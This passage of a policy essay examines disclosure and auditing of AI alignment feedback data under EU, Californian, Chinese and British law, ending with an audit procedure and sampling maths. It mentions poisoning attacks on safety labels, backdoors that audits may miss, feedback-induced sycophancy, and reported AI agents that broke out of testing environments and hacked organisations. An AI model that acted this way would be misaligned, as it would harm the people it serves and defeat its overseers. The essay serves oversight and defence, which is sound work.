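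Section 2.5 is the most informative, because it can identify a model whose traits might have passed into the new one. A complete entry for OLMo 3's preference data would list both Qwen models that wrote answers for it, but would not have to specify which model wrote the preferred answers. Blank and colleagues needed that detail to explain the trained model's sycophancy.

The section also leaves out models that only "clean or enrich" data. A developer who used a model to select 25,000 sycophantic comparisons from a public collection, as Hu and colleagues did, would therefore arguably not have to mention that model.

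Changes over time are also hard to follow. A developer that already trains on users' prompts answers "Yes" in section 2.4, and would give the same answer after adding thumbs-up votes as a reward. When a developer trains a model further, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data require a "materially significant" change. OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic update to GPT-4o after three days, so a similar update could be released and withdrawn between two versions of a summary.

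A summary can reveal more when it covers only a later version of a model. If the original model is already on the market and has its own summary, the developer can limit the new summary to the data used for the modification. The invented comparisons would then total 200 million tokens, and the developer would tick "Less than 1 billion".

Developers may disclose more than the template requires, and most sections have a box for optional comments. The hypothetical developer could publish the Merkle root of its training file in one of these boxes, and an auditor could later check it against the file.

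### The trade secret argument

Developers have commercial reasons to resist disclosing more detail. When the Act was new, Reuters' *EU's new AI rules ignite battle over data transparency* (2024) described training data as one of the industry's most closely guarded secrets. Slaughter and May's *How to train your GPAI model*, a law firm's commentary on an early version of the template, said that developers had become more reluctant to disclose their data as competition intensified, while copyright holders were pressing for more disclosure.

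The argument has some force for feedback data. The invented developer paid $120,000 for its human comparisons, which a competitor could easily afford. It was harder to find out which instructions, principles and weights produced a model that people liked. Once these were public, a competitor could copy them for nothing, and the developer could not make them secret again. Vendors' contracts may also forbid disclosure.

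The Commission accepted much of this. The Act requires the summary to be comprehensive but not "technically detailed", and to take account of trade secrets. The Commission explains in its notice that it required specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights. It therefore requires the most detail for public datasets and scraped websites, and much less for licensed data, because the copyright holders already know about the licences they signed. Developers do not have to disclose the exact mix of their data, and the Commission deliberately protected the "precise manner" in which they curate data and train models.

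Those are the facts an auditor of a feedback pipeline most needs. *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, by the European think tank Open Future, welcomes the inclusion of post-training alignment but objects that the Commission replaced exact figures on dataset size and composition with broad ranges. Open Future had proposed its own template with those exact figures.

Trade secrecy is a better reason for withholding some facts than others. The weight of each reward signal is part of a developer's training method, but a competitor would probably gain little from learning that 400 people in two countries made the comparisons, or that they were paid a dollar per judgement. The template could require such facts without exposing much of commercial value. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, point out that small open-source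 teams have published good summaries, so large companies can too. That answers complaints about the workload but not those about secrecy, because a team that already publishes its data has few secrets to protect.

### Confidential documentation and the AI Office's powers

The case for secrecy is also much weaker when the reader is a regulator who must keep the information confidential. Under Article 53(1)(a) of the Act, developers must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include the type and provenance of the training data, how the developer obtained and selected them, the number of data points, and the cleaning and filtering methods. The developer must also describe and justify its main design choices and state what it designed the model to optimise.

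The requirement to give reasons is significant because it addresses Orr's complaint that dataset documentation tells outsiders what a team did but not why. In the invented case, the documentation ought to explain why the developer switched from favouring complete answers to favouring brief ones, if that counts as a main design choice.

Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also describe any alignment and fine-tuning in detail. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from the confidential documentation but must still publish the public summary.

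The Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to help show that they comply, includes a standard form for this documentation. The form covers the methods and resources used to annotate data and the models used to generate synthetic data. Signatories commit to keeping each version for ten years after the model goes on the market and to protecting it from unintended changes. Blankvoort and colleagues note that xAI declined to sign the transparency chapter.

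An auditor at the AI Office would learn far more about the invented dataset from this documentation than from the public summary. It should give the number of comparisons from each source and describe the filter that removed 6,000 votes. The weight of four for each vote arguably counts as one of the design choices, but a developer could describe its reward signals without giving their weights. Neither Annex XI nor the form requires a record of each judgement, a hash of the training file or a signature from the vendor, so the documentation could be accurate without giving the auditor any way to confirm it.

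Protecting documentation from "unintended" changes does not stop deliberate ones either. The developer keeps its own documentation, so it could rewrite an awkward passage before handing the documentation over. Registering a hash of each version with an independent transparency log would expose the change, but the Code does not require this.

Articles 91 to 93 give the Commission ways to go further:

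- Under Article 91, it can request the documentation and any additional information it needs to assess compliance.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself, with the help of independent experts, if the information is insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including the source code.
- Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

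An official could use Article 91 to ask for the weight of user votes, the dates of both sets of instructions and the list of rejected judgements. The Commission can fine a developer for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading reply, but it would need evidence to detect one. An evaluation under Article 92 could measure sycophancy directly but would probably miss a backdoor.

The Commission's power to demand the 200,000 comparisons themselves is less certain. For high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, Article 74 explicitly gives national authorities full access to the training datasets. Articles 91 and 92 instead mention documentation, information and access to the model. The Commission could argue that a dataset is information, but a developer might dispute this.

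Article 10 also requires developers of high-risk systems to manage how data are sourced, annotated, labelled and cleaned, and to check for biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

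Even then, Article 10 may not apply to the feedback data of a general-purpose model. If a recruitment company builds a screening tool on the invented model, the duty falls on that company, which never saw the vendor's comparisons and would have to rely on what the model's developer told it. The Act requires the developer to give its business customers some information about the provenance and curation of its training data, but not the data itself.

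### From five documents to 80 summaries

Few developers published summaries in the first year. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues could find only four, all from small or open developers, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that was not labelled as a summary. They found nothing from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. In early March, they reported that the leading developers still had not published any summaries.

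Developers published more summaries as enforcement approached. On 7 August, five days after the Commission gained the power to impose fines, Blankvoort and Pandit's group at Trinity College Dublin counted 39 summaries and thought 20 more were missing (AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026)). By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website that tracks and grades the summaries, listed 80 of them and 46 models without one.

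These counts don't give a compliance rate, because one summary can cover several models and the list of models without one is preliminary. Of the 46 models on that list, 14 are Google's, six are Anthropic's, four are OpenAI's and four are IBM's. The site lists no summary from IBM, although IBM ranked first in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index. Some summaries may also exist that nobody has found. The lab complained that OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with its model documentation.

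The lab grades each summary with a method that Blankvoort and colleagues developed. Each of its 242 metrics covers one piece of information, such as the developer's name or contact details. An evaluator scores each metric 1, 0.5 or 0 and weights the score by importance, and a second person checks the assessment. The scores feed into a transparency grade, which combines clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and a usefulness grade, which combines how easy the document is to find and use with how easy it is to understand.

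| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A+ and A | A+ |
| Swiss National AI Institute | 2 | A and B+ | A+ |
| OpenLLM France | 2 | A | A+ and B+ |
| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C+ once, otherwise C | D+ |

The first four are open developers, and the gap between them and the last three is wide. The gap is weak evidence about feedback data, though, because only 42 of the 242 metrics cover user data (14) or synthetic and other data (28). The evaluators graded the documents without access to the training files, so even "correctness" can't show that a developer's account is true.

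The method can favour a developer that has less to disclose. If a developer answers "No" to a question, the evaluators skip the fields that depend on it. This is fair when the answer is right, but it means a nearly empty section can get full marks. The first summary for Apertus, the Swiss institute's model, scored 100% for transparency on synthetic and other data, and the evaluators marked usefulness as not applicable. Hugging Face described the synthetic data for its SmolLM3 model but put the information in the wrong field, and it scored 60% for transparency and 0% for usefulness on that section.

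### What developers write about feedback

A summary can get a good grade with very little detail about alignment data. The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers four versions of Apertus 1.5, two of which are "Instruct" models trained to follow instructions. It lists the large pretraining datasets by name, with their licences and a description of each. On feedback, the developer states that it used synthetic data but no user data, and no sources that would belong in section 2.6. The summary does not name the models that generated the synthetic data or indicate what the data were for. The lab graded this summary B+ for transparency and A+ for usefulness.

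The "No" in section 2.6 may well be accurate, since any human comparisons could have come from public datasets that belong in section 2.1. The summary also links to the code that prepared the post-training data for the first version of Apertus and includes a promise of the same for version 1.5. An auditor would learn much more from that code than from the summary. The template is most useful here for directing readers to better records, which a closed developer does not publish.

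The lab found that the leading developers tended to use unclear language, including in their answers about synthetic data. It criticised Anthropic's statement that "some data" had been collected up to a certain date. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method of filtering illegal content, which leaves readers unsure whether it used the method for that particular model.

In at least one document, Google described human feedback in terms that were hard to recognise. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* quotes the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, which lists synthetic data and data that Google generates in its business operations or obtains "directly from its workforce". Annotators' judgements might count as data from business operations or from the workforce. A reader can't tell whether the workforce includes a vendor's contractors, or whether these people wrote answers, compared them or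 did something else. The model card was not a public summary, but it shows how a developer can mention a source without giving an auditor anything to check.

Google has also published single summaries for whole families of models, whereas Anthropic and Mistral have published separate ones within a family. A family-wide summary is especially unhelpful for feedback data, because models with the same pretraining may differ mainly in their later training. The same problem could arise with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The lab found a summary for the Luna version but none for Sol, and suggested that OpenAI might not need a second one if Sol is based on Luna and does not differ significantly. An auditor who wanted to know why the two behaved differently would need the later training data for both.

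### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can order corrections, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission's *General FAQ*). The €15 million limit applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million, so one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of it. The Commission can also restrict access to a model (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

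The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. It contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. If a company ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine if it still does not answer.

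Feedback data is unlikely to be an early priority because the emphasis is on copyright, and a vendor's comparisons seldom raise the same copyright questions as millions of scraped web pages. The Commission also states in its notice that the AI Office will supervise the summaries without verifying whether a developer used any specific content. An official may ask whether the developer completed section 2.6 properly, but will not use the summary to trace an individual comparison.

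By 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced a fine over a training-data summary, so nobody yet knows how much detail it will insist on in sections 2.4 to 2.6. The most prominent cases so far concern AI agents that broke out of testing environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission sent requests about these incidents to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, which Euronews called the first test of the Act's enforcement (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

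People outside the AI Office may be able to help it find omissions. Mätzler reports that the office has opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. A whistleblower could be particularly valuable for feedback data, because if the invented developer had secretly trained on 2,100 extra comparisons, the engineer who added them would know.

Investigations may also start long after training. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, October 2026) describes draft rules that would set a five-year time limit for fines. Six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years. A developer that kept its documentation for ten years, as the Code requires, would still have its own description of the comparisons at the end of that time. But the vendor might by then have deleted the records linking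 each comparison to an annotator, which are the best means of checking whether the description is true.

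## Disclosure laws and proposals in the United States, China and Britain

California has taken a lighter approach than the EU. Its training-data law, AB 2013, requires developers to publish information on twelve broad topics but assigns no regulator to check it. China regulates the work of annotators directly, while the British debate has mainly been about copyright.

### California's twelve categories

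Under section 3111 of the California Civil Code, developers must post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their own websites before they offer a generative AI system to Californians. The duty took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers free and paid systems released since the start of 2022. The developer of the invented model might describe its 200,000 comparisons like this:

| Category | Possible entry |
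|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners | Contractors, users and our own models |
| 2. How the data serve the system's purpose | They make answers more useful and safer |
| 3. Number of data points, in general ranges | 100,000 to 1 million |
| 4. Types of data points | Preferences between two answers |
| 5. Copyright, trademarks and patents | Some text may be under copyright |
| 6. Whether purchased or licensed | Some purchased |
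| 7. Personal information | Yes, in some users' conversations |
| 8. Aggregate consumer information | None |
| 9. Cleaning or other processing, and its purpose | Duplicates and personal information removed, for quality and privacy |
| 10. Period of collection | 2026, continuing |
| 11. Dates of first use | May 2026 |
| 12. Use of synthetic data | Yes |

Even if all of this were true, a reader would not know that the annotators' instructions changed halfway through or that each user vote had a weight of four. The developer might not have to write even this much, because the law doesn't clearly require a separate entry for each dataset. A developer could describe its feedback and pretraining data together and give one total in the trillions of tokens.

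California's law covers feedback data, because Section 3110 of the Civil Code defines training to include testing, validating and fine-tuning. The summary must cover datasets used in the system's development, which probably include comparisons used to train a reward model, even if the developer never releases that model. The developer must also post documentation before any update that materially changes how the system works, including one from fine-tuning. An update like the sycophantic version of GPT-4o could therefore need new documentation.

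The fourth category is the most relevant to feedback because it requires developers to describe the types of labels in labelled datasets. It doesn't require them to say who chose the labels, what instructions those people followed or how often they disagreed. The first category covers "sources or owners", so a developer that owns the comparisons it bought could arguably name itself and leave out the vendor. Developers must also disclose whether they cleaned or otherwise modified the data and why, but not how many records they removed.

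The twelfth category may not cover all AI feedback. The law defines synthetic data generation as using seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. A model that writes new prompts in the style of old ones clearly does this, but one that reads two answers and picks one may not, so a developer could argue that its 50,000 AI judgements aren't synthetic data. The developer would still have to cover the judgements under the other categories, but none of those requires it to disclose that a model made them.

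The law isn't limited to large developers. *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Agarwal and Fattal, October 2026) explains that it also covers companies that substantially modify or fine-tune models. A small firm that trained an open model on 5,000 comparisons and offered it to the public might need its own summary, even if it knew nothing about the feedback data behind the original model. The law exempts systems used solely for security or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to a federal entity.

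The vague wording was a compromise. According to Shen and colleagues, industry groups objected that the bill was technically difficult and gave trade secrets too little protection. Legislators then replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" and allowed general ranges for their size.

### Enforcement in California

AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. The state would probably enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the twelve missing categories as one violation, a developer that published nothing would owe at most $30,000, a quarter of what the invented developer paid for its human comparisons. A court that counted violations differently could reach a much larger sum.

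Private lawsuits are possible but difficult. Shen and colleagues explain that a plaintiff must have lost money because the developer failed to disclose something, and can obtain only restitution or an order to comply. A customer who received flattering advice would struggle to show that they lost money because the disclosure didn't mention user votes.

Sokhansanj reported in January 2026 that California's Attorney General had neither issued guidance on AB 2013 nor begun enforcing it (*xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). The state's Justice Department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the disclosure requirement, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

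### What OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI published

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is about 250 words long and covers all the company's public systems. The sources it lists include synthetic data and information that "users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". OpenAI does not mention labels, comparisons or ratings. The company says it began collecting data in about 2018 and first used its datasets in 2021, so readers can't tell when any particular kind of feedback entered training.

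OpenAI's general page about its approach to data gives a more useful account of who supplies the judgements than the disclosure it wrote to comply with the law. The page lists human feedback from AI trainers, red teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave), employees and users whose settings permit it.

Anthropic's disclosure is longer and explicitly mentions feedback. Johnston reports in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* that it lists four types of data: text, images, human preference data, and safety and adversarial data. It also mentions data labelling services and contributions from users who opted in. This shows that Anthropic uses outside labelling companies, but not which ones or how much of the data they supply.

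Johnston thinks Anthropic's document falls short of the law. It gives the size of the datasets as "billions of tokens", which Johnston believes is too low by a factor of at least 10,000, and omits when Anthropic first used them. An AI-text detector classified the whole document as machine-written, and its file title still contained the word "DRAFT". Even so, Johnston considers it perhaps the best disclosure among the leading companies. Like OpenAI, Anthropic gives more information about feedback on another page, its notice on model training, where it explains that human reviewers evaluate several answers to the same prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy.

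xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the developer of Grok, also posted a disclosure while suing to block the law. Popular AI describes it as naming broad groups of sources, such as public internet data and third-party material, and Johnston calls it similarly vague. Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified a single dataset, and expects other developers to base their own disclosures on these two.

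### The trade-secret argument in xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and the Supreme Court has accepted since 1984 that a trade secret can count as property. xAI argues that publishing its secrets would destroy their value. To show that it protects them, it pointed out that its staff sign confidentiality agreements and that only people with approved access know where it keeps its datasets (Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*).

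xAI's takings claim has two versions. The first is that the law takes xAI's property outright, as when a state seizes land to build a road. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, knows of no case in which this argument has succeeded for a trade secret. The second is that the law interferes with the property so heavily that it amounts to a taking. To decide the second, a court would weigh the economic damage to xAI, the law's public purpose, and whether xAI could reasonably have expected to keep the information private.

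Hattingh doubts that a high-level summary reveals anything valuable. A company with a clever method of filtering data can disclose that it filters data and keep the method secret. The law also doesn't require developers to disclose how they divide their datasets between pretraining and post-training. Sokhansanj adds that OpenAI and Anthropic complied without apparent difficulty, so xAI would probably have to show that its own disclosure would do more damage than theirs. xAI replied in September that even a partial account of its sources could reveal to rivals what data to collect.

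xAI has a better point about timing. The law reaches back to models released in 2022, two years before California enacted it, and a company can't withdraw from a market it has already served. It also has no exemption for trade secrets, unlike California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which concern catastrophic risks from AI.

For feedback data, the defence of AB 2013 against xAI's trade-secret argument depends on the law requiring little disclosure. That argument would be much stronger if California amended the law to make developers disclose their annotators' instructions and the weight of each reward signal.

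### The compelled-speech argument

The First Amendment limits the government's power to force people to speak as well as to silence them. xAI wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. California prefers a lenient test from the Zauderer case, which covers purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures.

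xAI argues that the lenient test should cover only disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or speech that proposes a sale. It also contends that the law is partly about bias in AI, a politically controversial subject. Sokhansanj finds some of this weak, since the law doesn't require developers to report on bias at all. California argued in July that its law gives consumers facts for comparing products, which is "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)).

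The district judge, Jesus Bernal, chose a test between these two. On 4 March 2026 he refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement against xAI while the case continued. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, so California needed a substantial interest but not a compelling one. In passages quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, Bernal wrote that consumer curiosity is generally not a sufficient interest on its own, but that California might be able to show others. He saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win on free speech, but did not yet find it likely.

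The judge also found that the law was probably not too vague. His main complaint about xAI's case was that it relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI wouldn't describe its secret even in outline, which made it difficult for him to protect.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. By 28 November the court had not ruled. It is deciding only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so the constitutional questions will remain open whichever side wins, and developers must comply in the meantime.

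### Federal bills

The TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in July 2025, would let copyright owners use a subpoena to find out whether a developer trained on their work. An owner would need a good-faith belief that the developer had done so. If the developer ignored the subpoena, a court could presume that it had copied the work.

This bill would cover little feedback data. A novelist could ask about a passage that annotators saw in a prompt. But annotators who wrote demonstrations would usually have transferred any copyright to the vendor or developer, and choosing the better of two answers is unlikely to attract copyright at all. The bill would therefore reveal little about preferences, even to the people who supplied them. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

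The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, which Representatives Don Beyer and Anna Eshoo introduced in December 2023, was a closer fit. It would have directed the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, to write disclosure standards for developers of large models. The topics it listed included how developers edited or filtered their training data, how the data were labelled, and how developers checked that the labelling was valid. A rule on checking labels could have made the invented developer disclose that it never measured disagreement among its 400 annotators.

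A proposal from October 2026 would have firms disclose how they use AI to develop new models. This could include AI feedback, because a model that judges outputs helps shape the model trained on its judgements. But unless the rule explicitly mentioned such judgements, a firm might report only the agents that write its code or run its experiments.

### China's rules for annotators

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, explicitly regulate data labelling. Developers of services for the Chinese public must write clear and specific labelling rules, train their labellers, assess the quality of the labels and check a sample for accuracy. If officials inspect a developer, it must explain its labelling rules and the source, size and type of its training data.

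In 2025 China published more detailed national standards, which took effect on 1 November. GB/T 45674 covers the security of data annotation, including the platform, the rules, the annotators and the checks on their work. GB/T 45652 covers the security of data for pretraining and fine-tuning. The "T" marks a standard as recommended, so neither is binding by itself, but officials can use such standards to judge whether a company has met its legal duties.

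An earlier technical document, TC260-003 from February 2024, shows what this approach involves in practice:

- Annotators must pass an assessment before they start, and the developer must retrain them regularly.
- One person may not both label and review data within the same task.
- The developer must write separate rules for labels that make a model more capable and labels that make it safer.
- For capability labels, reviewers check a sample from each batch.
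- For safety labels, at least one reviewer must approve every item.

The last requirement would make Rando and Tramèr's attack on safety data harder. A reviewer who looked at every comparison would have a good chance of noticing that an annotator kept choosing harmful answers, even without recognising the secret phrase. If 40,000 of the invented vendor's comparisons concerned safety, reviewing them at the annotators' rate of one dollar each would cost $40,000. Review wouldn't expose the sycophancy that Blank and colleagues found, because no individual comparison looked wrong.

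These rules also serve the government's control of speech. The first group of risks in TC260-003 is content that violates "core socialist values", so a reviewer may have to reject an accurate answer on a political subject. An auditor outside China could use the same records to learn what officials had taught a model to avoid, but developers give their annotation rules to the authorities and don't have to publish them.

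### Britain

In Britain, "input transparency" usually means telling authors and artists which works a developer used for training. The House of Lords voted several times in 2025 to require this, and the House of Commons removed the requirement each time. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 instead required the government to report on copyright and AI, including whether developers should disclose which copyright works they use and how they obtain them.

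The Act itself imposes no duty to disclose training data. A duty limited to copyright works would not cover most of the invented dataset. The developer might have to list a news article that appeared in a prompt, but not the 400 people who judged the answers.

### Three gaps in disclosure rules

Shen and colleagues identify three reasons why disclosure rules fail to achieve their aims. The first, which they call a specification gap, is that a law does not require the information needed to serve its purpose. For instance, a law meant to protect data workers needs to cover who labelled the data and what they earned, but none of California's twelve categories covers this.

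The gap is especially wide for alignment. Developers can give some data more influence through the design of the training algorithm, and Shen and colleagues point out that no transparency requirement covers this. The weight of four on user votes is one such setting, though the EU's confidential documentation may partly cover it. China's rules have the narrowest gap on labelling, because they are designed to control labels and require annotation rules and reviews. But the list of topics that developers must explain to inspectors omits the models that wrote the answers.

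The second problem is enforcement, which Shen and colleagues illustrate with the record of American food labels. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration found that 48% of the products it sampled misstated their vitamin A or C content. It later gave up random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 it won only two court orders against misleading labels. Officials can check a vitamin claim by testing the food, but they can't find out what a chatbot's annotators earned by questioning the chatbot. They would need access to the developer's records or a complaint from someone who knew.

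California's disclosure law puts no agency in charge, sets no standard form and carries small penalties, while a developer that discloses candidly takes real risks. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid customers to use its models' output to build competing models. A developer that disclosed using one of those models for AI feedback could be sued, which might cost far more than a penalty for a vague summary. Chinese officials have stronger powers to inspect, but the public can't see the records, so outsiders can't judge how well officials use those powers.

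Even accurate disclosure may change nothing, a problem Shen and colleagues call the impact gap. Readers can act on the information only if they understand it and have an alternative to switch to. Shen and colleagues give the example of a US rule on labelling sesame, an allergen. Some companies began listing it in more products because they were unlikely to be punished for reporting too much. AI developers could similarly all state that their data "may include" feedback from users, and customers could not use that disclosure to choose between them.

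### The case for disclosure

Supporters of AB 2013 don't need to show that ordinary customers will read the summaries. Shen and colleagues themselves recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and charities, who can interpret them for everyone else. In a small example of this, Johnston's article compared Anthropic's claims with the statute and the company's other documents, and found specific omissions that a regulator could pursue.

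Hattingh argues that some risks become visible only after the information is public, just as scientists may discover that an ingredient is toxic years after it was first listed on a label. The history of feedback data supports this. When developers began pairing answers from a large model with answers from a small one, few people would have seen a reason to record which model wrote which answer. Blank and colleagues later needed that record to explain why OLMo 3 gave in to its users. Hattingh also expects information about sources to help people assess the risk of data poisoning.

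Several groups made related arguments to the Ninth Circuit in July 2026. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief arguing that large companies control what the public can learn about their systems, and that transparency laws can break that control. A group of AI researchers and policy organisations argued that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its data, and that undisclosed data can hide illegal material or test questions the model has already seen (MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026)).

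These are good reasons to require disclosure, but they support a more detailed law than California's. OLMo 3's sycophancy would have remained unexplained if its developers had published only "synthetic data: yes". Hattingh concedes that giving some information to regulators in confidence might satisfy part of the public interest. That seems the better arrangement for instructions, reward weights and rejected judgements, as long as public summaries still cover less sensitive facts such as annotators' pay.

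| Regime | What it requires about alignment data | Who sees it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 2013 | Types of labels, sources or owners, whether and why the developer cleaned the data, and whether it used synthetic data | The public | No assigned agency. The Attorney General can sue |
| US, TRAIN Act (2025 bill) | Records of copyright works used in training, which would seldom include judgements | The copyright owner who obtains a subpoena | A court, if the developer does not comply |
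| US, AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (2023 bill) | Potentially, how the developer filtered and labelled data and checked the labels | Depends on the rules the Federal Trade Commission would have written | The Federal Trade Commission |
| China, 2023 measures and 2025 standards | Annotation rules, training for annotators and checks on labels | Officials | The developer's own reviewers, and officials during inspections |
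| Britain, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Nothing | Nobody | Nobody |
| EU, AI Act | A brief public description and fuller confidential documentation | The public sees the first, and the AI Office can request the second | The AI Office |

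## Carrying out an audit of a feedback pipeline

Officials at the EU's AI Office can demand a developer's documentation, and Chinese officials can inspect its labelling rules. They then have to find out whether the documents are true. An audit of the invented pipeline could follow eight steps:

| Step | Access the auditor needs | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim | The developer's written statement and documentation | The claim is too vague to test |
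| 2. Obtain the hashes | Signed roots, ideally with log receipts | No hash dates from before training |
| 3. Check signatures and the chain | Every attestation, and each signer's public key | A step is missing, or a key or hash doesn't match |
| 4. Reconcile the counts | Totals for each step, invoices and training logs | Nobody can explain a difference |
| 5. Sample records | Any record the auditor picks, with the annotator's number | Bad records exceed the limit set in step 1, or the developer won't produce one |
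| 6. Re-judge some labels | The prompts, the answers and the instructions in force | Disputes cluster around one annotator or batch |
| 7. Interview people | The vendor's staff and randomly chosen annotators, in private | Their accounts contradict the records |
| 8. Report | Freedom to publish unwelcome findings | The developer can change the conclusions |

### From the claim to the counts

"We use high-quality human feedback" is a poor claim to audit because no evidence could prove it false. A developer could instead claim, for example, that 400 people made the 120,000 comparisons in a specific file, that at most 1% of the labels contradict the instructions in force at the time, and that it trained the reward model on that file.

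Developers shouldn't set all the criteria for an audit themselves. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access is only a first step while developers decide what counts as safe or as a conclusive test. For instance, when OpenAI tested what its model GPT-6 Astra could do, it counted the model's refusals as successes. That judgement was defensible, but OpenAI's report didn't distinguish it from a technical detail. A developer makes a similar judgement when it defines a labelling error. If it counts only the labels that a reviewer overturned, a vendor with no reviewers will have no recorded errors. The auditor should therefore write down what counts as a labelling error, and how many are acceptable, before seeing any data.

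*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the research institute AVERI and many other organisations, adds that checking a company's claims is of limited value if the claims are trivial. It recommends that auditors also apply outside standards. For labelling, OWASP's four requirements would be a start.

The auditor next collects the hashes. A root hash that the developer calculated after training doesn't show what the file contained beforehand, so the auditor needs one from before training, preferably with a receipt from an independent log. The auditor should also get the vendor's public key directly from the vendor, because a developer that supplies both the file and the key could have forged the signature.

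Checking the counts can reveal a lot. The totals in the attestations must agree with one another, from the 206,000 records collected to the 200,000 used in training. Financial auditors also check a company's books against records that other people hold, such as bank statements. The equivalent here is to check the vendor's invoices, which should total $120,000, and its payroll, which should show about $300 for each of 400 people.

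An auditor can also check the total number of comparisons against the training log. One pass through 200,000 comparisons in batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps, provided that the software gives each user vote four times the weight instead of showing it four times. If the log shows 3,158 steps, the developer could have used about 2,100 undeclared comparisons. If the developer swapped 2,100 declared comparisons for others, the total would stay the same, and only a proof of training could reveal the swap.

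### How many records to sample

Software can find swapped labels by comparing every label in the training file with the click the platform recorded, so auditors only need to sample records for faults that a person has to read the record to notice.

If a proportion *p* of the records is bad, an auditor who draws *n* records at random misses all the bad ones with a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one:

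n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Bad records among 200,000 | Proportion | Records to sample |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1% | 299 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 22 | 0.011% | About 25,500 |

The last row uses the number of poisoned refusals in one of Sanderson and colleagues' attacks, and adjusts for the sample being a large part of the dataset. Few auditors would read 25,500 records to look for 22 poisoned ones.

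All three figures apply only if the auditor recognises every bad record in the sample. An auditor who notices only half of them needs 598 records instead of 299 when 1% are bad. For some faults, including the one behind OLMo 3's sycophancy, no sample is large enough, because no single record looks wrong.

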